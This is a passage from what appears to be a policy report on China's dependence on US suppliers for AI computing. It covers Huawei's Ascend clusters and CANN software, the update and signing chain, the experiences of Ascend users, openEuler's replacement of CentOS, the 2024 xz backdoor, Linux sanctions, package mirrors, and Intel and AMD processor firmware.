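| Rented capacity lost, not replaced | 0 | 34 | 33 | 67 | 51% |
| Rented capacity replaced with Chinese chips | 0 | 34 | 66 | 100 | 34% |

The even split at home is a guess, and the table assumes that the rule closes the route completely. In both outcomes, Chinese computing on Nvidia chips falls by half. This removes the half with ordinary vendor support and leaves a half that includes smuggled chips and machines whose owners take only public downloads.

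Whether this is a real loss for the United States depends on how it hoped to use its influence. A threat to withdraw support from a landlord in Malaysia is useful only if Washington would carry it out, which would also hurt the landlord's other customers. With the new rule, Washington uses much of its influence at once to reduce Chinese computing power immediately. It retains some for later, because companies that obtain licences will have to satisfy US officials to keep them.

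Washington loses more if Chinese chips improve quickly. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run and says the industry is "progressing very fast". Companies that switch have to rewrite their software, because programs written for CUDA do not run unchanged on Huawei's CANN. Once they have done that, they have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the US government relaxes the rule.

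## Huawei Ascend clusters and their software

Chinese companies that give up Nvidia chips most often turn to Huawei, which supplied about half of the Chinese AI chips shipped in 2025. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerator and writes its firmware, driver and libraries, so no US company can withhold the updates the chip itself needs. Most Ascend clusters still use American code through the open-source PyTorch framework, but anyone can copy that code. However, Ascend users must accept younger software and depend on Huawei for almost every part of the machine.

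### Inside CloudMatrix384

The best documented Ascend system is CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 of Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processors into something close to a single machine. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Most of them work for Huawei, and the rest work for SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI cloud company.

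The system has 48 servers in 12 racks, with eight accelerators and four processors in each server. Four more racks hold switches. Each accelerator package contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and eight stacks of memory. Three networks connect the parts:

- **Unified Bus**, Huawei's own design, links every accelerator and processor in the system to every other. Traffic between servers loses less than 3% of the bandwidth it would have inside one.
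- **A network for accelerators only** connects them to other CloudMatrix systems, using an industry standard.
- **Ordinary Ethernet** connects each server to storage, management and users through Huawei's Qingtian network card.

Fast links matter because a large model does not fit on one accelerator, and the chips that share it must constantly exchange data. An Nvidia cluster typically combines Nvidia accelerators and network cards with Intel or AMD processors, all of which take firmware from US companies. Huawei supplies the accelerators, network cards and processors in CloudMatrix384, which removes several US suppliers.

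Huawei's cloud business rents out CloudMatrix384, its version of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and customers can also buy the SuperPoD hardware itself. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that more than 300 SuperPoDs had been deployed for over 20 customers by September 2025. At 384 accelerators each, that would be about 115,000 accelerators.

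### How a model reaches the chip

Huawei's CANN software has three layers, much like CUDA:

- **The driver** consists of modules in the Linux kernel and firmware for the accelerator. It starts the chip, divides up its memory and passes commands to it.
- **The runtime** carries out a program. It decides when each calculation runs and manages the memory that holds the data.
- **The libraries** contain ready-made routines for common calculations, such as multiplying matrices, and for exchanging data between accelerators.

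Another component, the graph engine, analyses all the calculations in a model together and merges small steps, so the chip spends less time waiting for instructions.

Engineers rarely write for CANN directly. They can instead write a model in MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, which works with CANN without an adapter. The Chinese AI company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, with MindSpore. MindSpore users run Huawei software at every layer between the model and the chip, but they have to rewrite any model that exists only in PyTorch.

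Since most models exist in PyTorch, Huawei also maintains an adapter called TorchNPU. PyTorch cannot run on Ascend by itself, so the adapter adds Ascend as a device type and matches each PyTorch operation with a CANN routine. Huawei had aligned more than 2,300 functions with PyTorch's own by May 2026, according to *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座*, 张's (2026) report from a Huawei developer conference.

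*Intern Lumina U2* (2026), which presents a model that understands and generates images, describes using the adapter to move code written for Nvidia chips to Ascend. The developers loaded a small module before the model's own code, and it redirected every request for a CUDA device to an Ascend one, so they did not have to change "cuda" anywhere in the model's files. They still had to work around differences in which routines were available, how some routines behaved, and how much memory each accelerator had.

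### One upgrade, from Huawei's site to the cluster

A company that wanted to move its Ascend cluster to version 2.12.0 of the adapter would need five packages, including the adapter. The installation instructions in Huawei's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026) pair that version with PyTorch 2.12.0, CANN 9.1.0, and a matching driver and firmware.

| Package | Who builds it | Where staff get it | US role |
|---|---|---|---|
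| Firmware | Huawei | Huawei's support site | None apparent |
| Driver | Huawei, though the server may compile part of it | Huawei's support site | Red Hat, if the server runs CentOS |
| CANN 9.1.0 | Huawei | Huawei's site | Some upstream code |
| PyTorch 2.12.0 | The PyTorch project | The project's own site | A US foundation hosts the project, and many contributors work for US companies |
| TorchNPU 2.12.0 | Huawei | PyPI, the public index of Python packages | A US non-profit runs PyPI |

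Huawei signs the first two packages itself. Huawei Cloud's *Preparing for Upgrade* (2023), a guide for an older Ascend server, tells customers to download a signature file with each package and not to use a package that fails the check. Huawei's *NPU Driver and Firmware Installation* describes a second check, in which the installer compares the package with a checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents. This catches a damaged download, but a forger who altered the package could also replace a checksum stored inside it. Protection against tampering therefore depends on the signature check, which an operator can skip.

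Staff install firmware and driver updates by hand. Following Huawei's *Upgrading NPU Firmware and Driver*, they log in to the server with full administrator rights, copy the packages to it, install the firmware and then the driver, and restart the machine. They then run a short command to confirm that the driver has loaded. A careful operator would upgrade one server first, run real work on it for some days, and only then upgrade the other 47.

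The driver must match the server's Linux kernel version. If Huawei offers no prebuilt driver for that version, the server compiles part of the driver from source, using files from the operating system's supplier. Huawei's *Installing the NPU Driver and Firmware* covers Chinese systems such as openEuler and Kylin, as well as Ubuntu, from the British company Canonical, and CentOS, which the US company Red Hat sponsors. An operator can therefore avoid relying on Red Hat for the upgrade by choosing a different operating system.

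The last two packages pass through American hosts and get the weakest check. By default pip, the standard installer for Python packages, relies on the site it downloads from and does not verify the publisher's signature. A mirror that holds tested copies would remove most of this weakness. Even without a mirror, an altered PyTorch would also reach American users, as an altered Nvidia driver would.

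Withholding updates would also achieve little. Huawei keeps the source code for its PyTorch adapter on GitCode, a Chinese site, with a copy on Microsoft's GitHub, so it could replace PyPI and GitHub within days. If Washington ended the export-rule exemption for published code such as PyTorch, Huawei would gradually have to do more of the work itself. Each adapter release fits one version of PyTorch, and on 15 October 2026 Huawei published seven releases to cover versions from 2.7.1 to 2.14.0.

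A company that rents CloudMatrix384 from Huawei Cloud leaves most of these steps to Huawei. Zuo and colleagues describe management programs that run on the Qingtian card in every server, allocating machines and configuring the networks. The customer doesn't have to worry about a foreign supplier in the lower layers, but it can't test a firmware update before Huawei applies it.

### What the published source changes

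Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open CANN's source code to compete better with the closed CUDA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source*. Huawei planned to release the ready-made routines in September and core components such as the graph engine in December, according to its *Ascend* (2025). The driver's source also appeared in December. Huawei had opened more than 50 code repositories and over 800 routines by May 2026, according to 张.

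Some of the most sensitive parts were not included. Xu promised only open interfaces for the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, not its source code. Huawei went a little further in August 2026, when it released the intermediate code underlying its BiSheng compiler, according to Singh's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. That code builds on LLVM, a compiler project that began at a US university. The accelerator's firmware seems to remain closed, since Huawei's *driver* (2025) does not list it among the three main parts of the published driver.

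Ascend's published source code makes its software considerably easier to inspect than CUDA, most of whose libraries are closed. A bank's engineers or a state evaluator can read how the driver handles commands and look for flaws or hidden functions. The installed package may not match the published source, so a cautious operator would compile its own copy. Operators and evaluators still have to take the firmware on trust, although it runs closest to the hardware.

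Huawei keeps more control over CANN than the word "open" suggests. The *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* lets people use and change the software only for systems with Huawei's AI processors, a restriction that most definitions of open source would rule out. Huawei can also end the licence if a user breaks its terms, or sues anyone over a claim that CANN infringes the user's patents or copyrights. The user must then delete the software.

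A competitor therefore cannot adapt CANN for its own chips. An operator in a dispute with Huawei would have the code and perhaps the skill to maintain it, but might not have the legal right to do so. Part of the driver is also licensed under the GNU General Public License, which Huawei cannot withdraw from users who comply with it. The adapter has a similarly permissive licence. These terms matter more to a private company in a commercial dispute than to a Chinese ministry, which could probably make Huawei grant whatever rights it needed.

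Outsiders have a formal role in CANN's development. 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) describes a steering committee, project committees, and interest groups through which companies and universities take part. The article reproduces a Huawei manager's presentation and does not show how often the outsiders' views prevail.

### Foreign dies and memory

Ascend accelerators have sometimes relied more on foreign suppliers than their software has. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, had found dies from TSMC of Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea in samples of the Ascend 910C. The physical evidence is strong, but how the parts reached Huawei is less certain, because TSMC says it has not supplied the company since 2020. In 2024, TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after TechInsights found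 a TSMC die in an earlier Ascend model.

The makers of these parts cannot use them to access a working cluster. TSMC manufactures dies to its customers' designs, and Huawei supplies the firmware that runs on Ascend dies. Memory stacks contain fixed circuits and are operated by the accelerator's controller, which Huawei also designed. There is no public sign that any of the three manufacturers issues updates for these parts after sale. If all three cut off China, every installed Ascend chip would work as before.

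Export controls aim to limit Huawei's future production, since a shortage of foreign memory restricts how many accelerators it can build. Xu said the Ascend 950 series would use Huawei's own memory, called HiBL and HiZQ, which would reduce its dependence on foreign memory if Chinese factories can make enough.

Storage drives are a more likely exception. They contain firmware that their makers update, and an Ascend server can hold drives from a foreign company. But an operator can replace a drive far more easily than an accelerator, so this dependence is minor.

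### Sixteen accelerators and twelve patches

Independent accounts of daily work with Ascend are rare. The most detailed is Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a July 2026 field study from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Yu ran two models on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 accelerators:

- **DeepSeek-V4-Flash**, compressed to about 300 gigabytes, graded the answers of twenty other language models to questions about values and safety. Each of the twenty had answered tens of thousands of prompts.
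- **DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision**, at about 540 gigabytes, answered questions about images from two standard tests.

Both ran on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, with a plug-in for Ascend. Yu had to apply twelve patches to the plug-in's source code before the models would start and give correct answers.

Several of the faults had gone unnoticed because the standard set-up keeps all of a model's layers in one stage. The image model was so large that Yu had to split its layers into two stages. One fault was especially dangerous because it caused no crash. It merged streams of data that should have stayed separate at the boundary between the stages, and the model kept producing wrong answers. Yu warns that a successful launch proves little, since start-up tests use different parts of the code from real requests.

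Yu also had to give up features that normally make models faster.

| Feature | What it does | Why Yu turned it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence parallelism | Splits a long input between accelerators | The split text no longer matched the size of the image data |
| Fused expert communication | Combines sending data between accelerators with calculating on it | It needed information that the image model did not supply at start-up |
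| Graph capture | Records a series of steps so that the chip can repeat them quickly | Risk of failures while recording, on the image model |
| Speculative decoding | Drafts the next piece of text early and checks it afterwards | Unstable, so the safest set-up for the text model left it out |

The accelerators sometimes failed under sustained load, and each failure stopped the program. The error messages indicated that routines had tried to access memory outside the permitted range, but Yu could not find the cause because the chip reported little more than numerical codes. As a workaround, a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

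Speed was also disappointing. The text model worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six, the queue grew, more requests failed, and total output fell.

Both models eventually worked. The image model scored 48.0% and 57.8% on its two tests, as good as or better than the same model in its original software. Yu acknowledges that the study covers one machine and one version of the plug-in, that the models were deliberately difficult, and that later releases have probably fixed some of the faults. The study is not a controlled comparison with Nvidia, whose chips also fail under heavy use, as Meta found when it trained Llama 3.

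Huawei's engineers report much better results on the same family of chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, by Huawei's xDeepServe team (2025), describes a commercial service that runs models from DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and others. At its peak, each accelerator produced 2,400 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 in a similar test, and calculated that their system got more output from each unit of theoretical computing power than Nvidia systems did in published results.

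The two accounts are compatible, because Huawei's staff can change any layer from the firmware up and tuned the system for a few important models, while Yu could change only the top layer. Huawei's service also needs elaborate mechanisms to detect hung programs and stalled transfers, and its first method of recovery was to restart the whole cluster. An ordinary customer's experience probably falls between the two, and closer to Yu's for a new or unusual model.

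### Training on Ascend

Training is the harder test, because thousands of accelerators must work together for weeks. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei trained the model of that name on about 6,000 Ascend accelerators, and the model performed comparably to DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and uses 39 billion of them for each token.

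The reported model FLOPS utilisation for Pangu Ultra MoE was 30.0%. This is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum that goes into useful calculation. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia H100s. The comparison is rough because Pangu Ultra MoE's design requires more communication between chips, which tends to lower the figure.

Better software can raise efficiency without a single new chip. If updates lifted the figure from 30% to 40%, the same cluster would do as much work as

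6,000 × 40 / 30 = 8,000

accelerators had done before. Ascend operators therefore have more to lose from missed updates than operators whose software is already mature, and the company that could withhold those updates is Huawei.

A later model supports the claim that Ascend chips can handle the whole of training. Huawei says it did all the initial training of openPangu-2.0-Pro, which has 505 billion parameters, on Ascend 910B chips and without Nvidia GPUs. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) notes that, if others can validate this, the model would be the first published one above 500 billion parameters to be trained this way. Huawei has since made the claim easier to check by releasing the training code, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

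Other examples are less impressive than their size suggests. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-reading model with 671 billion parameters that Huawei researchers trained on Ascend. However, they started from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with Nvidia chips. The training on Ascend added about 106 billion tokens, under 1% of the total.

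MindVL also shows that Huawei's tools derive partly from American code, since its training software builds on Megatron-LM, an open-source library from Nvidia. Nvidia cannot withdraw the code it has already published, but if it stopped publishing improvements, Huawei would have to do without them. The researchers found that one common type of calculation ran slowly in CANN 8.0 and replaced it with an equivalent matrix multiplication.

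Most of this evidence comes from Huawei. Intern Lumina U2 and Zhipu's GLM-Image are useful exceptions because their developers apparently trained them entirely on Ascend. However, neither is a test of language-model training at the scale of Pangu Ultra MoE.

### Why some operators stay with Nvidia

The best-known failure involved DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company, encouraged by the government, had tried to train its next model on Ascend but returned to Nvidia chips after persistent technical problems, even though Huawei had sent a team of engineers to help. DeepSeek still planned to use Ascend to run the finished model.

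That division of labour is common because a failed accelerator disrupts training more than it disrupts serving users. An operator serving users can restart the accelerator and repeat a few requests, but a failure during training may force thousands of others to stop and go back to the last saved version of the model. Operators will therefore tolerate Yu's half-minute checks and automatic restarts much more readily when serving users than when training.

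Engineering costs also favour large operators. A company has to find and write its twelve patches whether it owns 16 accelerators or 16,000, and Yu points out that it must retest them with each new version. ByteDance can spread that work over an enormous number of chips, but a hospital with two servers cannot, so it will prefer Nvidia, whose software needs little attention once installed, or rent a finished service from Huawei Cloud. If it chooses Nvidia, it will keep needing American drivers even though a Chinese chip with enough computing power is available.

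DeepSeek has recently done some of this work for other Ascend users. In October 2026, the company and Huawei released open-source programming tools for Ascend, including libraries for calculation and communication, according to Uko's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend for its own customers, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports.

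Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, explains that DeepSeek's release matters because developers had tuned most inference software for CUDA for years. Adapting it to Ascend was slow and brought little immediate return. The release came nearly five months after Yu's study and may already have made parts of the study out of date. But the code is for running models, so it does much less for companies that hesitate to train on Ascend.

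### One supplier for almost everything

Moving to Ascend concentrates trust in one supplier. The hypothetical Shanghai server at the start of this report had five suppliers in three places. In CloudMatrix384, Huawei designs the accelerators, processors and main network, and writes the driver, libraries and one of the frameworks. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* compares this approach to Apple's and Oracle's. The parts can run separately, but Huawei has optimised them to work together, which makes it inconvenient to mix in parts from another supplier.

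A single faulty release, or someone who stole Huawei's signing keys, could therefore affect several layers of a cluster at once. The damage would spread more slowly than in the CrowdStrike failure, because staff install the updates by hand. Less-tested code adds to the danger, because memory errors like those Yu encountered are sometimes also security flaws, though nothing in the study indicates that an attacker could exploit these particular errors.

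One answer from defenders of the policy is that publishing the source invites outsiders to find the mistakes. There is some evidence that outsiders are working with the code. *LiveCANNBench* (2026), for instance, describes how researchers built a test of AI programming tools from over 400 real tasks in CANN's public repositories. But people who write new routines or fix slow ones are not necessarily looking for security flaws, and outsiders cannot examine closed firmware.

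The other answer is state support. The government has certified several Ascend chips for official buyers and reportedly steers state-funded data centres towards Chinese products. Huawei's programme with the Ministry of Education puts Ascend courses into universities, which should produce more engineers who can maintain Ascend systems. Huawei is therefore unlikely to abandon its customers, and Beijing is unlikely to let it. State support is weaker evidence of the code's quality, since guaranteed buyers give Huawei more users to report faults but also less reason to fear losing them.

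Switching from a US supplier to Huawei is probably still good for a Chinese operator's security. Its own government already has legal authority over it, so depending on Huawei adds less political risk than depending on a US company. But Huawei Cloud also began selling its Ascend 950 cluster service outside China on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A company in Brazil or Thailand that rents it would depend on a foreign supplier under Beijing's authority, much as Chinese companies depend on Nvidia.

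### Chinese chips that follow CUDA

Several other Chinese makers have chosen to imitate Nvidia's software, so that customers can move with less rewriting.

| Maker | Approach |
|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Its MUSA software resembles CUDA and includes a tool that converts CUDA programs |
| MetaX | Its programming interface closely follows CUDA's |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Developers can adapt CUDA programs with limited changes |
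| Hygon | Builds on AMD's open-source ROCm, whose interface mirrors CUDA's |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Reportedly lets engineers reuse programs written for Nvidia chips |
| Huawei, Cambricon | Their own interfaces, with adapters for PyTorch |

Each chipmaker builds and signs its own drivers, so this kind of compatibility does not give Nvidia an update channel. A Moore Threads chip never contacts Nvidia or installs Nvidia's files. These chips would keep receiving updates even if the US government banned Nvidia from all dealings with China.

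Companies that imitate CUDA still depend on Nvidia's decisions. When Nvidia adds functions to CUDA, developers start to use them, and the imitators have to catch up. Nvidia's licence also forbids translating the output of its CUDA tools to run on other companies' chips. Developers can still recompile their own source code for MetaX chips, but MetaX has to write its own versions of Nvidia's closed libraries.

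CUDA-compatible chips are also easier to leave. A company that has kept its programs in CUDA could return to Nvidia within weeks if both governments allowed it, whereas one that has spent a year on CANN would hesitate. Compatible chips let Beijing replace Nvidia sooner, but the switch to Huawei is more lasting.

New programming languages may make this distinction less important. Triton, from the US company OpenAI, and TileLang let engineers write a routine once and compile it for different chips. The tools that DeepSeek and Huawei released in October 2026 include Ascend support for TileLang. As more developers work this way, switching between Nvidia and Ascend should become easier in both directions.

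## Operating systems and servers beneath the accelerators

A server with AI accelerators also needs an operating system, general-purpose processors, and firmware to start and manage it. Huawei supplies most of these parts in CloudMatrix384, but a server with another Chinese maker's accelerators may well use Intel processors. Chinese organisations have replaced American operating systems faster than American processors, because anyone can copy and rebuild Linux, but only Intel can fix a fault inside an Intel chip.

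### The end of CentOS

For years many Chinese companies ran their servers on CentOS, a rebuild of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Red Hat, a US company that IBM owns, charged for the original and its support, while CentOS users got nearly identical software and fixes for free. In December 2020 Red Hat announced that it would stop updating CentOS 8 at the end of 2021, more than seven years earlier than planned. Support for CentOS 7 ended in June 2024. Red Hat kept CentOS Stream, which previews changes for its next commercial release, but many operators did not want to run important work on a preview.

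A US company closed a free update channel for commercial reasons, not on government orders, and its users faced much the same problem as customers under an export ban. Their servers kept running, but they had to pay someone for fixes, write their own or switch to another system. For those who switched, choosing a Chinese system took little extra effort.

The main Chinese replacement is openEuler, which Huawei published as open source in 2019 and gave to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese non-profit, in 2021. *Chinese Open-Source Server OS Initiatives Are Starting to Challenge Western Influence* (Saunders, 2024) traces openEuler's roots to CentOS. The two use the same package format, so administrators could keep many of their tools and habits. Kylin, from KylinSoft, and UOS, from UnionTech, are commercial systems with paid support. According to Huawei Update, a news site about Huawei, both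 companies were among nine organisations that released systems based on openEuler's 2022 version. Moving from CentOS to Kylin can therefore mean adopting openEuler with a support contract. Alibaba and Tencent, which run some of China's largest AI clusters, maintain their own CentOS-compatible systems.

Saunders puts Windows at 24% of the world's server market and Linux at 62%, but Windows is rare in AI clusters, and AI developers work mainly on Linux. Windows is more common on office machines. The Chinese government's procurement rules of December 2023 require departments to phase it out (Fortune, 2024).

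### Twenty-two million installations

The latest deployment figures come from openEuler's own conference in Beijing on 13 November 2026. 李 (2026), in *openEuler发布面向Agentic Infra的操作系统*, reports that Xie Shaofeng, chairman of the OpenAtom Foundation, expected total installations in China of openEuler and the systems based on it to pass 22 million. 吴 (2026), in *openEuler发布面向Agentic Infra的操作系统，全球协同共建AI生态*, also reports a forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that these systems will make up 61% of China's new server operating systems in 2026.

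| Date | Total installations | Share of new installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 1.7 million | 19% |
| End of 2025 | More than 16 million expected | |
| November 2026 | More than 22 million expected | 61% forecast for 2026 |

The middle figure is from openEuler's *Empowering AI Acceleration* (2025), and the earliest is from Huawei Update.

These totals cannot simply be numbers of servers. They rose by about 6 million in a year, but Chinese customers buy only some 4 to 5 million new servers annually, and 61% of that would be 2.4 to 3.1 million. The other installations may be older servers that changed systems, virtual machines, or small devices, since openEuler also has an embedded version. A cumulative total also includes retired servers. In its June bulletin, openEuler (2026) counted 7.25 million users, which is a different measure. The trend is still clear, but nobody seems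 to have published a separate figure for AI clusters.

### A kernel fix on its way to Shanghai

Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take control of a server, and reports it privately to the kernel's security team. The maintainer of that part of the code reviews a fix, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merges it into the main version. Greg Kroah-Hartman's team then copies the fix into the older versions that most servers use and gives the flaw a public number.

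openEuler's 2024 release is based on one of those older versions, Linux 6.6. According to openEuler (2024), a member of its security committee tracks each flaw while engineers assess it, fix it and publish a notice. If the flaw affects openEuler, its kernel group merges the fix, and openEuler builds and signs new packages. KylinSoft and UnionTech do the same for their own customers, with their own keys. In Shanghai, the data centre's staff copy the new packages to their mirror, check that the accelerator's driver works with the new kernel, and restart the servers a few at a time.

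| Who decides | What they can do | What others can do if they refuse the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux maintainers | Rewrite, delay or reject it | openEuler can write its own |
| openEuler's kernel group | Adapt it, wait, or judge it unnecessary | KylinSoft can take it directly from Linux |
| KylinSoft or UnionTech | Test it and choose the release date | Customers can complain or change supplier |
| The data centre's staff | Test it, postpone it or never install it | Nobody else can install it |

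Most of these decisions happen in China. openEuler's developers also have to do more of the maintenance as its releases age. In December 2024, Linux maintainers stopped supporting version 4.19, which openEuler used in its 2020 release. Since then, openEuler's developers have had to adapt later fixes themselves.

American companies also take part in the Chinese stage. According to openEuler, AMD joined the project in 2025, and Intel and the British chip designer Arm are also members. The 2026 conference speaker list in openEuler (2026) includes an AMD engineer in China who is also a committer in the kernel group, a role that normally carries the right to approve changes. AMD has an ordinary commercial reason to take part, since its processors must work well with the system its Chinese customers use. Colleagues from Huawei, KylinSoft and UnionTech can inspect the engineer's approvals.

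Those colleagues have a lot to read, because the Linux project now catalogues several thousand kernel flaws a year. 吴 reports that openEuler planned to have AI help with 80% of flaws by the end of 2026. That should speed up fixes, though fewer people might read each one closely.

A fix for xz, a compression program on most Linux systems, gives some idea of how quickly openEuler now releases updates. The xz developers repaired an ordinary memory flaw on 3 April 2025, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025041868* (2025) lists openEuler's update under 18 April, about two weeks later.

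### The xz backdoor

A year earlier, xz had carried something much worse, a hidden backdoor. Someone using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers, released it in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in February and March 2024. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils* (2024) explains that it interfered with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, and let an attacker with the right key run commands without a password. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why a program was running slowly, and disclosed it on 29 March. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

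openEuler reported that none of its versions contained the backdoor. Its engineers had noticed a security risk in the new xz on 28 March, a day before the public disclosure, and checked their 2020 and 2022 releases and the 2024 release they were still testing. openEuler does not explain the early date, but Linux distributors often warn one another privately before a flaw becomes public. openEuler's *CVE-2024-3094 Vulnerability Analysis* recommended version 5.2.5, which dates from 2020. Chinese commercial systems built on the same openEuler releases would have inherited the old version unless their makers had replaced it, so those editions of Kylin and UOS were probably safe as well.

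Some American users were more exposed. Red Hat told people to immediately stop using Rawhide, the experimental edition of its Fedora system, and said that test users of Fedora 40 might also have received a bad version of xz. openEuler escaped because it was slow to adopt new versions, which is a normal policy for servers and had nothing to do with China. Slow adoption did not protect against the ordinary flaw of April 2025, which was also in older versions of xz.

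The xz backdoor shows how hard it would be to use upstream code against one Chinese cluster. Jia Tan could not choose who installed xz, and the bad versions went to distributions in any country that took new releases quickly. A US agency that tried the same thing would have endangered American users too, as with an altered Nvidia driver. The agency's code would also have had to get past openEuler, perhaps a commercial distributor, and the cluster's own staff. An upstream project therefore provides no directed channel, meaning a way to send one customer a file that others do not receive.

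But if the backdoor had spread unnoticed, the attacker could later have used the key to enter only the machines of interest, provided that their remote login was reachable. Many clusters accept logins only from an internal network, which would have made this much harder. The backdoor also worked only on x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, so a Kunpeng server would have been immune even with the bad version installed.

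### The Russian maintainers

The 2024 dispute over Russian developers concerned access to the Linux project itself. On 18 October Kroah-Hartman removed close to a dozen people with Russian links from the kernel's list of maintainers, according to The Insider's *I'm Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* He cited only "various compliance requirements". Saran (2024) reports in *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* that he said they could return if they supplied enough documentation. James Bottomley, another maintainer, later published the legal advice, which It's FOSS reproduces. The advice excludes anyone whose employer is under US Treasury sanctions or is owned by a company that is.

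The removed developers lost their official say over the code, but they could still download, change and run Linux. Russian companies lost a convenient way to get their own changes into the official version.

Huawei has avoided this so far because it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, not the Treasury's main sanctions list. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) explains that Treasury sanctions do not affect a company on the Entity List unless the Treasury also adds it to its own list. It also notes that the sanctions rules, unlike the export rules, do not always exempt public technology. The Treasury has given no clear guidance on how the sanctions apply to open source.

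If the Treasury did add Huawei to that list, the foundation's advice suggests what would follow:

- Huawei could still download Linux, because published source code generally seems to count as exempt information.
- Linux developers could accept an unsolicited repair from a Huawei engineer, but should not discuss it with the engineer or ask for improvements.
- A driver that made Huawei's own processor work with Linux would probably be unacceptable, even if another company submitted it on Huawei's behalf.
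- The same limits would apply to any company in which Huawei owned at least half.

The third of these would hurt most. Huawei would have to keep its Kunpeng code outside the official kernel and adapt it to every new version. openEuler already has the engineers and repositories for that work, so Chinese users would still have Linux, but with higher costs and slower updates.

### GitHub, PyPI and the Chinese mirrors

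Hosting sites are easier to use against a particular country than the projects they host, because a host can see roughly where a request comes from. In 2019, Microsoft's GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions, but left public code available. PyPI's US operator would also have to comply with such sanctions.

Chinese developers have prepared for losing access to foreign software sites, partly because those sites are slow from inside China. Tsinghua University and Alibaba, among others, run mirrors of PyPI and many Linux distributions. There is no complete Chinese copy of GitHub, but the Chinese sites Gitee and GitCode hold copies of many popular projects. If GitHub blocked China, developers there would lose access to their GitHub accounts and discussions, but new public code would still reach them through colleagues abroad.

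A mirror also protects against a file targeted at one cluster. When a cluster in Shanghai downloads PyTorch from Tsinghua's mirror, PyPI has no contact with the cluster and cannot send it a special version. The cluster's operator trusts Tsinghua instead. The mirror does not reduce the risk that all PyPI users share from malicious uploads, because it copies those packages too.

PyTorch is in much the same position as Linux. Meta created it, and a US foundation hosts it. Huawei joined the foundation in 2023 and has a seat on its governing board. Losing the project's future work would hurt Chinese companies more than losing access to its website. Chinese developers could maintain their own copy of PyTorch, but AI researchers elsewhere would keep writing their models for the original, and the two would gradually diverge.

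### Intel and AMD processors

General-purpose processors prepare data for the accelerators, start their programs and handle storage and networks. Chinese companies still buy large numbers of American ones. In February 2026 Intel warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months, and AMD warned of eight to ten weeks for some products, according to RTÉ's *Intel, AMD notify customters in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, which names Alibaba and Tencent among the clients. By July both firms were signing longer purchase agreements with Chinese server customers, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026). TechNode's *Intel and AMD sign longer term server CPU deals* (2026) adds that some agreements cover about one year and that the companies had discussed terms of two years or more with some customers. Those customers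 evidently expect to install American processors into 2027 or 2028, and a server can run for five years after that.

Intel and AMD correct many processor faults with microcode updates, small sets of instructions that change how the processor carries out some operations. An update is lost when the power goes off, so the server loads it again at every start. Each company signs its microcode, and its processors reject any without that signature. Both companies publish files that Linux distributions can redistribute, so a Chinese operator can get them from openEuler or a local mirror.

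Management firmware is distributed more privately. Intel's Management Engine is a small, separate controller that starts before the main processor and helps run the machine. AMD's counterpart is the Secure Processor. Intel and AMD write and sign this firmware, then give it to server makers such as Inspur and Lenovo, which include it in their own updates. An altered version meant for one cluster would therefore have to pass through a Chinese server maker and then the operator's staff.

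Withholding patches is more realistic, and Intel warns investors about it. In its annual report for 2025, the company says export restrictions may impede its delivery of patches to some places and customers, "potentially leaving systems unpatched and open to exploitation". It adds that sanctions lists may include organisations with which it needs to share information about flaws. Washington would find it hard to keep published microcode out of China, but could more easily stop Intel's private deliveries to a server maker.

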